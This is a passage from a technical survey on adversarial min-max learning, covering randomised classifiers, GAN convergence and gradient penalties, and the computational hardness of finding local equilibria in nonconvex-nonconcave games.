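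A similar question arises with the applicants in *Strategic Classification*, and *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) also finds conditions under which a randomised classifier beats the best deterministic one. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024), however, shows how to replace a classifier that adds random noise with a deterministic one of similar robustness, by fixing a set of random draws in advance.

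The benefit of a mixed strategy is still difficult to measure. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) examines defences that use an image generator to clean up each input, a highly random process. It counts robustness as genuine only if it remains when the attack and the test use the same random draw, and attributes the rest to attacks being harder to find. This is a useful check for weak attacks, but it is too strict for a mixed strategy, which helps only because the attacker doesn't know the draw.

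Much recent work instead uses randomness to obtain a guarantee. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that if the majority is clear enough, no change to the image within a certain distance can alter that answer. The guarantee doesn't depend on hiding anything from the attacker or on finding an equilibrium. However, according to *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026), the amount of noise needed to remove vulnerable spots causes many errors once the classifier is more complicated than a linear one. The same paper says that adversarial training protects only against the kinds of attack the defender anticipated.

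## Generative adversarial networks: local equilibria and gradient play

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns random noise into images, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an image is real. The generator is the attacker, and the discriminator is the defender because it filters out fakes. Unlike in spam filtering, the developers want to keep the attacker, and they usually discard the defender after training.

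Neither network can compute a best response to the other, so each takes small gradient steps to reduce its own loss. The question is then whether these steps settle at a local equilibrium.

### The original convergence claim

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the game

$$\min_G\max_D\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\log D(x)+\mathbb{E}_{z}\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big),$$

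where $D(x)$ is the discriminator's estimate that $x$ is real and $G(z)$ is the image the generator makes from noise $z$. If $p_g$ is the distribution of generated images, the best discriminator is

$$D^*(x)=\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)}.$$

Suppose the real data are two equally common pictures, A and B, and the generator produces A 90 per cent of the time. The best discriminator gives A a 36 per cent chance of being real and B 83 per cent, so the generator gains by producing B more often. If the generator shifts a little at a time and the discriminator re-optimises after each shift, play converges to an even split, where the discriminator gives both pictures a 50 per cent chance. If the generator instead jumped to its best response, it would produce only B. The discriminator would then rate A as more likely to be real, and the two would cycle.

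Goodfellow and colleagues prove that the gradual procedure works for any data. Once the discriminator has responded, the generator's loss is convex in $p_g$ and lowest only where $p_g$ equals the data distribution. The game is convex-concave in $p_g$ and $D$, so the order of moves hardly matters.

But the proof lets the generator choose $p_g$ directly and the discriminator choose any function, whereas developers can adjust only network weights. Mixing two image distributions evenly gives another distribution, but averaging the weights of the two networks that generate them need not give a network that generates that mixture. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not extend to networks and point to their good performance instead. In their experiments, the discriminator also took only one step per generator step. They suggest that the generator maximise $\log D(G(z))$,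 which gives it larger gradients early in training but makes the game general-sum.

### Gradient play on the simplest game

In simultaneous gradient play, both sides step at once, using slopes measured at the current point. If $x$ minimises $f$ and $y$ maximises it, a step of size $s$ gives

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-s\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x},\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+s\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial y}.$$

For $f=xy$, the game that extragradient solves, the new point is $(x-sy,\ y+sx)$. Its squared distance from the equilibrium at $(0,0)$ is

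$$(x-sy)^2+(y+sx)^2=(1+s^2)(x^2+y^2),$$

so every step multiplies the distance by $\sqrt{1+s^2}$. With $s=0.1$, a thousand steps multiply it by about 145. Ten thousand steps of size 0.01 cover the same ground and multiply it by only 1.6, but no fixed step size makes the distance shrink. If the players take turns instead, with $y$ using the new value of $x$, they circle the equilibrium indefinitely for any step size below 2.

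This game is convex-concave and has exactly one equilibrium, so the failure comes entirely from the learning rule. With non-convex losses, learning can also fail because no equilibrium exists.

### Local Nash and local Stackelberg points

Write $f_x$ and $f_{xx}$ for the first and second derivatives of $f$ in $x$, and similarly for $y$. At a local Nash equilibrium, no small change of $x$ lowers $f$ and no small change of $y$ raises it. A point qualifies if

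$$f_x=f_y=0,\qquad f_{xx}>0,\qquad f_{yy}<0 .$$

For networks, the second derivatives are matrices, so $> 0$ means positive definite and $< 0$ means negative definite. Every local Nash equilibrium satisfies the weaker versions of these conditions, with $\ge$ and $\le$.

Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, argue that this is the wrong test for GANs and adversarial training, where one player moves first. They propose the local minimax point, which is a local Stackelberg equilibrium with $x$ leading. It judges a small move by $x$ only after $y$ has responded. If $f_{yy}<0$, then $y$ has one best response nearby, and that response changes by $-f_{xy}/f_{yy}$ per unit of $x$. Substituting it into $f$ gives the leader's curvature, and a point with $f_x=f_y=0$ qualifies if

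$$f_{yy}<0,\qquad f_{xx}-\frac{f_{xy}^2}{f_{yy}}>0 .$$

The subtracted term is never positive, so every point that passes the strict Nash test passes this one too. The converse fails for

$$f=-x^2+4xy-2y^2 .$$

At the origin both slopes are zero, $f_{xx}=-2$, $f_{yy}=-4$ and $f_{xy}=4$. The origin is not a local Nash equilibrium, because with $y$ fixed at 0 the loss is $-x^2$, and $x$ can lower it by moving in either direction. But $y$'s best response to $x$ is $y=x$, which makes the loss $x^2$, so $x$ stays at 0 if it is the leader. The curvature formula gives $-2+16/4=2$.

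Gradient play settles at this point even though $x$ would gain by leaving it. For very small steps the two players move at rates

$$\dot x=2x-4y,\qquad \dot y=4x-4y .$$

The solutions of a pair of linear equations like this settle if the matrix of coefficients has a negative trace and a positive determinant. Here the trace is −2 and the determinant is 8. When $x$ moves away from 0, $y$ moves in the same direction, and once $y$ has moved far enough, the slope pushes $x$ back. With steps of 0.1 from $(1,0)$, $x$ first rises to 1.28, but after ten steps play is at $(-0.34, 0.22)$ and spiralling in. If $y$ stayed at 0, $x$ would grow by 20 per cent a step.

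This stability holds only for small moves. If both choices must lie between −1 and 1, the game has no pure Nash equilibrium, and alternating best response jumps between $(-1,-1)$ and $(1,1)$ forever.

Jin and colleagues also show that the smooth game $f=\sin(x+y)$ has no local Nash equilibrium. Wherever its slopes in $x$ and $y$ are both zero, its curvatures in $x$ and $y$ have the same sign, so one player can do better by moving. A global Stackelberg equilibrium still exists if both players' choices are limited to closed and bounded sets, as with the image classifiers, but it can be very hard to find.

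### A gradient step for a leader

A player in ordinary gradient play treats the other side as fixed, as in a Nash equilibrium. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, give the leader a different slope, which includes the follower's expected response:

$$f_x-\frac{f_{xy}}{f_{yy}}\,f_y .$$

In the example this is $(-2x+4y)+(4x-4y)=2x$. The leader now moves $x$ directly towards 0 whatever the value of $y$, the follower moves $y$ towards $x$, and the players no longer spiral.

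They prove that in zero-sum games the only stable resting points of this rule are local Stackelberg points that satisfy the strict conditions. Ordinary gradient play has a weaker property: if each side has a single number to choose, any point where it settles with $f_{yy}<0$ and $f_{xx}<0$ is a Stackelberg point. This holds because the determinant in the stability test is the leader's curvature multiplied by $-f_{yy}$ ($8=2\times4$ in the example). The argument fails in higher dimensions, and Jin and colleagues show that gradient play can settle at points that are not Stackelberg points for either order of play.

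The convergence theorem of Fiez and colleagues covers noisy slopes, which developers get when they estimate a slope from a small batch of images. It assumes that:

- the noise averages to zero, and the slopes change smoothly;
- both learning rates shrink towards zero, slowly enough that play can still travel any distance, and the leader's shrinks faster than the follower's;
- for any fixed choice by the leader, the follower's steps lead to a single response;
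- the leader's own path, given those responses, leads to a single resting point.

Under these conditions, bounded play in a zero-sum game converges to a local Stackelberg point with probability 1. Neural networks don't satisfy the last two conditions globally, but a local version of the result requires them only near a Stackelberg point and applies to play that starts nearby. In general-sum games, which include GANs with the modified generator loss, the rule can also converge to points that are not Stackelberg equilibria.

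The leader's step takes a lot of computation because it involves the inverse of the follower's matrix of second derivatives. Fiez and colleagues approximated this step for networks with millions of weights, and after 2,900 batches their generator produced realistic handwritten digits. When they used a GAN to learn a covariance matrix, their rule needed fewer steps than simultaneous gradient play, which cycled.

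### Two learning speeds

Letting one side learn faster also makes it a follower, and takes less computation. In the game $f=-x^2+4xy-2y^2$, suppose $y$'s learning rate is $\tau$ times $x$'s. The trace becomes $2-4\tau$ and the determinant $8\tau$, so ordinary gradient play settles only if $\tau$ is above 1/2.

| Follower's rate relative to leader's | Eigenvalues | Play near the origin |
|---|---|---|
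| 1/4 | $0.5\pm1.3i$ | spirals out |
| 1/2 | $\pm2i$ | circles |
| 1 | $-1\pm2.6i$ | spirals in |
| 3 | −4 and −6 | moves in without circling |
| 10 | −2.2 and −35.8 | follower catches up quickly, then both move in |

As $\tau$ grows, the slower eigenvalue approaches −2, the rate at which a leader would descend its own loss of $x^2$. The side that updates faster becomes the follower, as in credit scoring.

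In 2017 Heusel and colleagues applied separate learning rates to the generator and discriminator of a GAN and claimed, in their paper's title, that training converges to a local Nash equilibrium. Jin and colleagues call the assumptions behind this result strong. One is that the best discriminator weights change continuously as the generator changes. Some such assumption is necessary, because the origin of the game in the table is not a local Nash equilibrium at any learning rate.

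### The Dirac-GAN

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) reduces a GAN to two parameters, $\theta$ and $\psi$. All the real data are at 0, and the generator places all its samples at $\theta$. The discriminator gives a sample at $x$ the score $\psi x$, where a positive score means "fake". With the usual logarithmic loss, the only equilibrium is $\theta=\psi=0$.

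Suppose $\theta$ is positive. The discriminator raises its slope $\psi$, which pushes the generator back towards 0. The slope is steepest when the generator reaches 0, so the generator overshoots, and the same process happens in reverse once $\theta$ is negative. Near the equilibrium, the game behaves like $f=xy/2$. With infinitely small steps, $\theta^2+\psi^2$ stays constant, but simultaneous steps of any fixed size move play away from the equilibrium.

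Separate learning speeds do not help, because they only turn the circles into ellipses. The assumption that Heusel and colleagues needed also fails, because for any $\theta$ other than 0, a steeper slope is always better for the discriminator, so it has no best response.

Nagarajan and Kolter proved in 2017 that GAN training converges locally when the real and generated data are both spread smoothly over the whole space. Photographs probably aren't spread this way, since most arrangements of pixels look like noise. When data is confined to a thin surface, the discriminator can slope steeply away from that surface even if the generator is already perfect. Mescheder and colleagues think this explains much of the instability people see in practice.

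The remedy is to penalise the discriminator's slope. In the Dirac-GAN the penalty is $\gamma\psi^2/2$, and near the equilibrium the rates become

$$\dot\theta=-\tfrac12\psi,\qquad \dot\psi=\tfrac12\theta-\gamma\psi .$$

The trace is $-\gamma$ and the determinant is 1/4, so gradient play converges for any positive penalty if the steps are small enough. With steps of 0.1, a small initial error grows about 3.5 times over a thousand steps without the penalty, but shrinks to about 2 per cent of its original size with $\gamma=0.1$. At $\gamma=1$ the parameters stop circling the equilibrium. The penalty also gives the discriminator a best response near the equilibrium. Against that response, the generator's loss is about $\theta^2/(8\gamma)$, which is lowest at $\theta=0$.

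Mescheder and colleagues define two versions of the gradient penalty for real networks. $R_1$ penalises the discriminator's squared slope at real images, and $R_2$ penalises it at generated ones. They prove that training with either converges at a linear rate if it starts close enough to an equilibrium, the learning rate is small, and the generator can reproduce the data exactly. Adding random noise to the data also makes the Dirac-GAN converge.

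Other popular remedies fail this test. The Wasserstein GAN caps the discriminator's slope, so its best slope jumps from one extreme to the other as $\theta$ passes 0, and a fixed number of discriminator steps cannot follow the jump. Its variant WGAN-GP penalises slopes for differing from 1, which keeps pushing a perfect generator away from the solution. Mescheder and colleagues do not explain why developers had nevertheless used WGAN-GP successfully on images. In their image experiments, unregularised training soon produced only a few kinds of image, while $R_1$ kept training stable on all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

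### GANs with no Nash equilibrium

All these proofs assume a generator that can match the data. In that case, a perfect generator and a discriminator that gives every image the same score form a Nash equilibrium. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, point out that this equilibrium may not be useful, since a generator that exactly matches a finite training set has only memorised it. Developers also often restrict the generator in ways that prevent a perfect match.

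Farnia and Ozdaglar's counterexample uses normally distributed data with a standard deviation above 1, such as 2, and a generator that can shift its own normal distribution but cannot raise its standard deviation above 1. The generator's closest match has the same centre as the data and a standard deviation of 1. The discriminator then rates samples far from the centre as more likely to be real, because the real data are more spread out. If the discriminator stays fixed, the generator gains by shifting its distribution to either side, so the closest match is not part of a Nash equilibrium. They prove that no other generator and discriminator pair is an equilibrium either, for the original GAN and for two kinds of Wasserstein GAN, although the proof for the more common kind covers only one dimension.

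The shift plays the same role as $x$ in $f=-x^2+4xy-2y^2$. It helps the generator only while the discriminator stays fixed. If the data are instead narrower than any distribution the generator can produce, the discriminator scores the centre higher, the generator cannot gain by moving away from it, and both Wasserstein versions have a Nash equilibrium.

To test whether real training ends at a Nash equilibrium, researchers trained three kinds of GAN on handwritten digits and on photographs of faces for 200,000 generator steps. They then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000 steps. In all six cases the generator's images lost all their quality and its loss fell quickly, which it could not have done at a local Nash equilibrium.

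They propose a weaker concept, the proximal equilibrium, in which the discriminator may respond to the generator's move but pays for moving far:

$$V_\lambda(G,D)=\max_{D'}\ V(G,D')-\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert D'-D\rVert^2 .$$

Here $V$ is the value of the original game, and a proximal equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game with value $V_\lambda$. A very large $\lambda$ stops the discriminator from responding and recovers the original Nash equilibrium, while $\lambda=0$ gives the Stackelberg equilibrium with the generator leading. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) uses this range of equilibria as a general notion of GAN convergence. In the game with $x$ and $y$, the origin is a proximal equilibrium for $\lambda$ up to 4.

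When Farnia and Ozdaglar repeated the freezing test with $\lambda=0.1$, which let the discriminator adjust a little, the loss hardly changed and the images kept their quality. This suggests that the networks had stopped near a proximal equilibrium, though the optimiser's failure to find an improvement does not prove that none exists.

### Where trained networks come to rest

The freezing test can't be used to distinguish a network at rest from one still moving. In *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019) measured slopes and curvatures to check which was the case. They trained GANs with two losses on a mixture of two bell curves, on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10.

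At the end of training the gradients were small, so the networks were close to a stationary point. In most cases the eigenvalues indicated that this point was stable, and their large imaginary parts showed that play circles around it, as in the toy games. But the generator was never at a minimum of its own loss, because a small move in some direction would have lowered that loss if the discriminator had stayed fixed. The networks were therefore not at a local Nash equilibrium, though they still produced good images.

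Berard and colleagues computed only the largest eigenvalues, because finding all of them takes too much computation for a large network. A single clearly negative curvature is enough to rule out a Nash equilibrium, but stability requires every eigenvalue to have the right sign, so their evidence for stability is weaker.

These points are not necessarily Stackelberg equilibria either. On CIFAR-10, with the modified loss that Goodfellow and colleagues suggested, the discriminator could also still improve by moving in some direction, which a follower at a Stackelberg equilibrium cannot do. Fiez and colleagues did find apparent Stackelberg equilibria that were not Nash equilibria when they trained small networks on a mixture of four bell curves. On a mixture of eight, ordinary gradient play cycled until the learning rates had fallen and then seemed to reach a Nash equilibrium, while their own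 update rule reached a Stackelberg equilibrium that was not a Nash equilibrium. Both generators ended up producing output close to the data.

### Newer networks with a local convergence proof

In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) combine these penalties with better networks and a relativistic loss, in which the discriminator scores each generated image against a real one instead of judging it alone. This discourages the generator from leaving out kinds of image, because it can no longer push all its fakes just past one boundary. They prove that gradient play on this loss can fail to converge without a penalty, but converges locally with $R_1$ or $R_2$ under assumptions similar to those of Mescheder and colleagues.

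On a dataset with 1,000 kinds of image, training with $R_1$ alone diverged early despite the proof of local convergence, and varying the penalty's strength from 0.1 to 100 did not help. The theorem applies only near the equilibrium, and an untrained generator is far from it. Early in training, penalizing the discriminator's slope at real images did little to limit the slope at generated images, where it exploded. With both penalties, training was stable and the generator produced all 1,000 kinds, compared with 693 for the classic loss with the same penalties.

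The resulting network, R3GAN, omits most of the tricks that kept earlier GANs stable. The Fréchet Inception distance measures image quality by comparing statistics of real and generated images, and lower scores are better. On photographs of faces, R3GAN scored 2.75, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2, a widely used earlier GAN. On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, it scored 2.09 with a single pass through the generator, while a strong diffusion model, which refines an image over many passes, scored 2.23 with 79 passes.

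Most of the improvement came from the architecture. In shorter training runs on the faces, the new loss lowered the score of a stripped-down StyleGAN2 only from 12.46 to 11.65, and modern network components then lowered it to 7.05. Huang and colleagues argue that the stable loss let them change the components. They had not yet tested R3GAN on larger ImageNet images or on generating images from text. Outside image generation, *Temporal Difference Flows* (2025) uses the relativistic loss with both penalties for its GAN baseline and lowers the penalty strength from 0.05 to 0.005 during training.

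## The computational difficulty of finding a local equilibrium

Gradient play can circle or diverge even in very simple games, and the remedies come with conditions that neural networks may not meet. A series of results, most of them from 2026, shows that no efficient algorithm is likely to find even a stationary point in every smooth game between two opposed players. At a stationary point, neither player can gain much, to first order, by a small change of strategy. Gradient descent finds such a point efficiently when a single player minimises a smooth function.

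### A quantity that falls at every step

Let $f$ be a function whose gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. A gradient-descent step of size $1/L$ then satisfies

$$f\big(x-\tfrac1L\nabla f(x)\big)\ \le\ f(x)-\frac{1}{2L}\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2 .$$

While the slope is steeper than $\varepsilon$, every step lowers $f$ by more than $\varepsilon^2/2L$. If $f$ starts at most $B$ above its minimum, there can be at most $2LB/\varepsilon^2$ such steps. With $L=B=1$, descent reaches a point where the slope is 0.1 or less within 200 steps, however many coordinates $x$ has.

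The defender moves to lower $f$ and the attacker moves to raise it. Suppose $f=xy$, with both choices between −1 and 1, and play starts at $(1,1)$. The defender moves to $x=-1$, the attacker to $y=-1$, the defender to $x=1$ and the attacker to $y=1$, which returns play to its starting point after $f$ has taken the values −1, 1, −1 and 1. If both players wanted to lower $f$, play would stop after the first move. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, use this contrast to explain why the problem is harder when players are opposed. When both players minimise, the value of $f$ measures progress along a path of improving moves, whereas with opposed players the same values keep recurring and the path can return to its starting point.

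An algorithm could instead lower the squared slopes, since these are all zero at an interior stationary point. But Dong, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods*, point out that such substitutes are generally non-convex, so descent can stop at a point where the slopes are not zero. For example, suppose a function $f$ of one variable has slope $x^3/3-x+1$. Starting from $x=2$, descent on the squared slope stops at $x=1$, where the slope is still 1/3, while descent on $f$ continues to the stationary point near −2.1.

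### What the algorithms are asked to find

Suppose each player chooses $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, the defender choosing $x$ to minimise $f$ and the attacker choosing $y$ to maximise it. A pair $(x^*,y^*)$ is an $\varepsilon$-approximate first-order stationary point if

$$\nabla_x f(x^*,y^*)\cdot(x-x^*)\ge-\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad \nabla_y f(x^*,y^*)\cdot(y-y^*)\le\varepsilon$$

for all allowed $x$ and $y$. Away from the limits, both gradients must be close to zero. At a limit, a player may have a steep slope as long as it points outside the allowed range.

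Such a point always exists. Suppose both players take a gradient step, then move any number that leaves its range back to the nearest limit. This update is a continuous map from the allowed set to itself, so by Brouwer's theorem it has a fixed point, which is an exact stationary point.

The first-order condition is a weak test of how good a point is. Daskalakis and colleagues give the example $f=(x-y)^2$, where each player chooses one number. It has no pure Nash equilibrium because the defender wants to match the attacker and the attacker wants to get away, but every point with $x=y$ is still stationary. At $x=y=0.5$ the attacker could gain 0.25 by moving to 0 or 1, but any move shorter than 0.1 gains less than 0.01. Requiring protection against large moves makes the problem much harder, and Daskalakis and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard even to decide whether a point with that protection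 exists. Local Nash and Stackelberg points also satisfy the first-order condition, so the hardness results below concern a weaker requirement than either.

### PPAD and CLS

Theorists compare problems that always have a solution with a puzzle called End-of-the-Line, because NP-hardness is not a suitable measure of their difficulty. The puzzle has $2^n$ numbered rooms and two short programs that give the next and previous room of any given room, if there is one. Room 0 has a next room but no previous one. Since no room has more than one predecessor, the line from room 0 must end somewhere, and the task is to find that end or an end of some other line. Following the line from room 0 always works, but with $n=100$ it could take more than $10^{30}$ steps.

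PPAD is the class of problems that can be efficiently translated into this puzzle. A problem is PPAD-hard if every problem in PPAD can be efficiently translated into it, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a finite two-player general-sum game is PPAD-complete, as is finding an approximate Brouwer fixed point. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Such an algorithm for any PPAD-hard problem would give one for every problem in PPAD. Most theorists doubt that one exists, but nobody has proved that it doesn't.

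Continuous local search (CLS) is a smaller class. In its version of the puzzle, every room also has a number that rises along each line, much as $-f$ rises along a path of gradient descent. Fearnley and colleagues proved in 2021 that finding a stationary point of a minimisation problem is CLS-complete. This is consistent with the bound of $2LB/\varepsilon^2$ steps, because the problem is hard only when $\varepsilon$ is exponentially small. With two opposed players, the problem is already hard when $1/\varepsilon$ is a power of $d$.

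### Coupled constraints

Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding an approximate local equilibrium is PPAD-complete if the players' constraints are coupled, meaning that each player's allowed choices depend on the other's current choice. They also proved that any algorithm that can only evaluate $f$ and its gradient needs exponentially many evaluations in the worst case.

Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, describe the kind of function behind these proofs. Let $M$ be a map whose fixed points are hard to find, and let

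$$f(x,y)=\big(M(x)-x\big)\cdot(y-x).$$

The attacker's gradient is $M(x)-x$, and the defender's downhill direction differs from it only by a term proportional to the gap between $x$ and $y$. If the constraints keep that gap tiny, both players move towards $M(x)$ and can stop only where $M(x)$ is close to $x$.

This function is linear in $y$, and games of that kind are tractable when the players' constraints are independent, so the difficulty comes from the coupling. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) proves PPAD-hardness even for bilinear objectives, which are linear in each player's choice. Coupling is unnatural in most adversarial learning. For example, the permitted weights of a spam filter do not depend on the latest spam.

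*The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2025) proved that, even without coupling, finding a stationary point with $x=y$ in a symmetric game, where $f(x,y)=-f(y,x)$, is PPAD-complete. This holds even for quadratic functions. If both players use the same learning rule from the same starting point, they always make identical moves, so they can converge only to such a point. No rule of this kind can therefore converge in polynomial time in every symmetric game unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time. The result did not rule out fast convergence for rules that treat the two players differently.

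### A proof for independent constraints

In February 2026, Bernasconi and Castiglioni proved that finding a local equilibrium is PPAD-hard even when each player can choose any numbers between 0 and 1, whatever the other player chooses.

Hardness is simple to prove for general-sum games. One player is rewarded for keeping $x$ close to $M(y)$ and the other for keeping $y$ close to $x$, so at equilibrium both are at a fixed point of $M$. This construction doesn't work in a zero-sum game, because if one player gains by moving closer to the other, the other gains by moving away.

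Bernasconi and Castiglioni start from a circuit of logic gates that contains loops, in which each wire carries 0, 1 or an undefined value. Finding values that satisfy all the gates is PPAD-complete. For each wire, the defender chooses one group of numbers and the attacker chooses another. The wire counts as carrying 0 if the two groups are close together and 1 if they are far apart. The objective includes a term $s\,H$ for each wire, where $s$ is the value the wire's gate should produce, computed from that gate's input wires, and $H$ depends only on the wire's own two groups.

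When $s=0$, this term disappears and the remaining terms have the form $c\,(x-y)^2$. Whichever sign $c$ has, one player gains by closing the gap between $x$ and $y$ and can always do so. The gap is therefore almost zero at a stationary point, and the wire carries the correct value, 0.

When $s=1$, $H$ has to push the groups apart. The construction needs $H$ to be zero whenever the groups coincide, but any such $H$ has an equilibrium at which they coincide, by a Brouwer argument. Bernasconi and Castiglioni could not remove these unwanted equilibria, so they made them hard to find by choosing $H$ so that each one solves a second PPAD-complete problem, a linear variational inequality. Every stationary point then solves either the circuit or this second problem, and a solution to either one also solves End-of-the-Line.

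Each wire feeds other gates, which disturbs the players' incentives by an unknown amount. The proof therefore uses $n$ copies of each number, with values of $c$ spaced evenly over a range that grows in proportion to $n$. The disturbance grows only like $\log n$, so for large $n$ some values of $c$ almost cancel it.

### Exponentially many queries

PPAD-hardness rules out a fast algorithm only if PPAD contains problems that no fast algorithm can solve. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues removed this condition in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (May 2026). They gave the circuit extra gates whose behaviour an algorithm can discover only by querying them, and replaced the second problem with a Brouwer problem that also needs exponentially many queries.

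They prove that, when $1/\varepsilon$ grows like a power of $d$, the number of evaluations of $f$ and its gradient must grow at least like $2^{d^c}$ for some constant $c>0$. The bound applies even to an algorithm that can do unlimited computation between evaluations. Access to higher derivatives, up to any fixed order, doesn't help either.

### Simple functions and few dimensions

Finding a local equilibrium is hard even for functions simpler than the ones in these proofs, which contain whole circuits. In June 2026, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues proved PPAD-hardness for quadratic functions in which no variable is squared and each variable appears in at most three terms (*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*). Such a function is linear in each variable when the others are fixed. Its non-convexity comes from products of two variables that belong to the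 same player, such as $x_1x_2$.

Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) independently obtained a similar result in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*. Both papers apply it to games between two teams, where teammates share a payoff but choose separately. Bernasconi and colleagues show that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard even with two players on each side. One attacker and one defender with finite lists of options can efficiently find an equilibrium of their zero-sum game, but two defenders who choose independently against two attackers may not be able to.

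All these constructions need many variables. If each player chooses only one number, an algorithm can check every point on a fine grid, which takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ evaluations. Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026) prove in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that any deterministic algorithm needs at least on the order of $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ evaluations, a bound that roughly triples with each extra digit of accuracy. When the algorithm is given the program that computes $f$, the problem is CLS-hard. It is still not known whether the two-dimensional problem is also PPAD-hard.

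### When only one side's problem is non-convex

The problem becomes tractable if the attacker's payoff is concave in its own choice. The attacker can then get close to a best response by following its gradient, and the defender again has a single quantity to lower, the worst-case loss $\Phi(x)=\max_y f(x,y)$. For example, the condition holds if a neural network with a smooth loss faces an attacker who chooses probabilities over a fixed list of attacks, because the expected loss is linear in those probabilities.

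Pan, Zheng and Li (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic First-Order Oracle Complexity for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization*, determined how many evaluations this case requires. They assume that $f$ is smooth, that both sets of choices are convex, and that the attacker's is also closed and bounded. Their two targets are a point that is stationary for both players and a stationary point of $\Phi$, which is what a defender who leads would look for. Since $\Phi$ can have kinks, they measure the slope of a smoothed version. For each target they give an algorithm and prove that no deterministic method using only values and gradients can reduce the number of evaluations by more than a constant factor.

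| Problem | Evaluations needed | For $\varepsilon=0.01$, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| One player minimising | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 10,000 |
| Concave attacker, stationary for both players | $\varepsilon^{-5/2}$ | 100,000 |
| Concave attacker, stationary for a leading defender | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | 1,000,000 |

None of these rates depends on the number of variables.

### Noisy methods that settle on a cycle

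The hardness theorems imply that an algorithm may take too long to find a local equilibrium, but it may also settle somewhere else. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, study gradient play, extragradient and several related methods that use noisy gradients, with simultaneous or alternating updates. They assume that the noise averages to zero and has limited variance, and that the steps shrink to zero at a suitable rate.

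Under these conditions, all the methods end up following the path that gradient play would take with infinitely small steps and no noise. In minimisation, that path leads to stationary points. With opposed players it can lead to a cycle that contains none. One of their examples is

$$f(x,y)=xy+a\left(\tfrac12y^2-\tfrac14y^4\right)$$

with a small positive $a$. With infinitely small steps, the squared distance from the origin changes at the rate $2a(y^2-y^4)$. Averaged over a circle of radius $r$, this is $a\,(r^2-\tfrac34r^4)$, which is positive for small $r$, negative for large $r$ and zero at $r^2=4/3$. Play therefore approaches a cycle of radius about 1.15 from both sides. The only stationary point is the origin, and play moves away from it.

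Extragradient solves $f=xy$ exactly, but with shrinking steps it ends on this cycle for any small $a>0$. With a fixed step size $s$ and no noise, each extragradient step near the origin multiplies the squared distance from the origin by about $1+as-s^2$, so play moves inwards instead if $s$ is larger than $a$. However, the origin is not a good outcome for the attacker, because it could gain by moving $y$ in either direction.

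In a second example, a stable stationary point exists, but an unstable cycle surrounds it and pushes play away. Methods that start outside the cycle are very unlikely to reach the point, and the averaged strategies can converge to a point that isn't stationary. Hsieh and colleagues also tried second-order methods and Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes, and found similar failures in these examples. They say it is an open question whether such cycles occur in large networks, and they don't claim that the cycles are the main reason GAN training fails.

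### Worst cases and structured games

A hardness theorem shows that no efficient algorithm solves every game in a class, but the games people train may be much easier. Berard and colleagues found that most gradients were small in the trained GANs they measured, so ordinary training had come close to a stationary point.

The theorems also describe how difficulty grows with size, so we can infer little from them about any particular network. In the query bound of Bernasconi and colleagues, a circuit with $m$ wires becomes a game in which each player chooses $d \approx m^{12}$ numbers. The circuit needs about $2^{m^{1/3}}$ queries, so the exponent grows like $d^{1/36}$, which is only about 1.8 when $d$ is a billion. The bound also requires the accuracy to improve as $d$ grows. Bernasconi and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm could reach any fixed accuracy with a number of queries polynomial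 in $d$.

Proofs of convergence for games where both problems are non-convex rely on extra structure, and several of them restore a quantity that falls. One common assumption is a Polyak–Łojasiewicz or Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz condition on the attacker:

$$\lVert\nabla_y f(x,y)\rVert\ \ge\ c\,\big(\Phi(x)-f(x,y)\big)^{\theta},$$

for positive constants $c$ and $\theta$. It implies that the attacker's slope can be zero only at a best response, so following the gradient cannot leave the attacker stuck at a poor attack. The PGD runs of Mądry and colleagues, which reached similar losses from many starting points, are consistent with something like this for image attacks but don't establish it. As Dong and colleagues explain, a weaker version applies only near best responses, but the attacker then has to start near one.

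Another approach assumes a Minty condition. Let $z=(x,y)$ and $G=(\nabla_xf,-\nabla_yf)$. The condition requires a point $z^*$ such that

$$G(z)\cdot(z-z^*)\ge 0\quad\text{for all } z,$$

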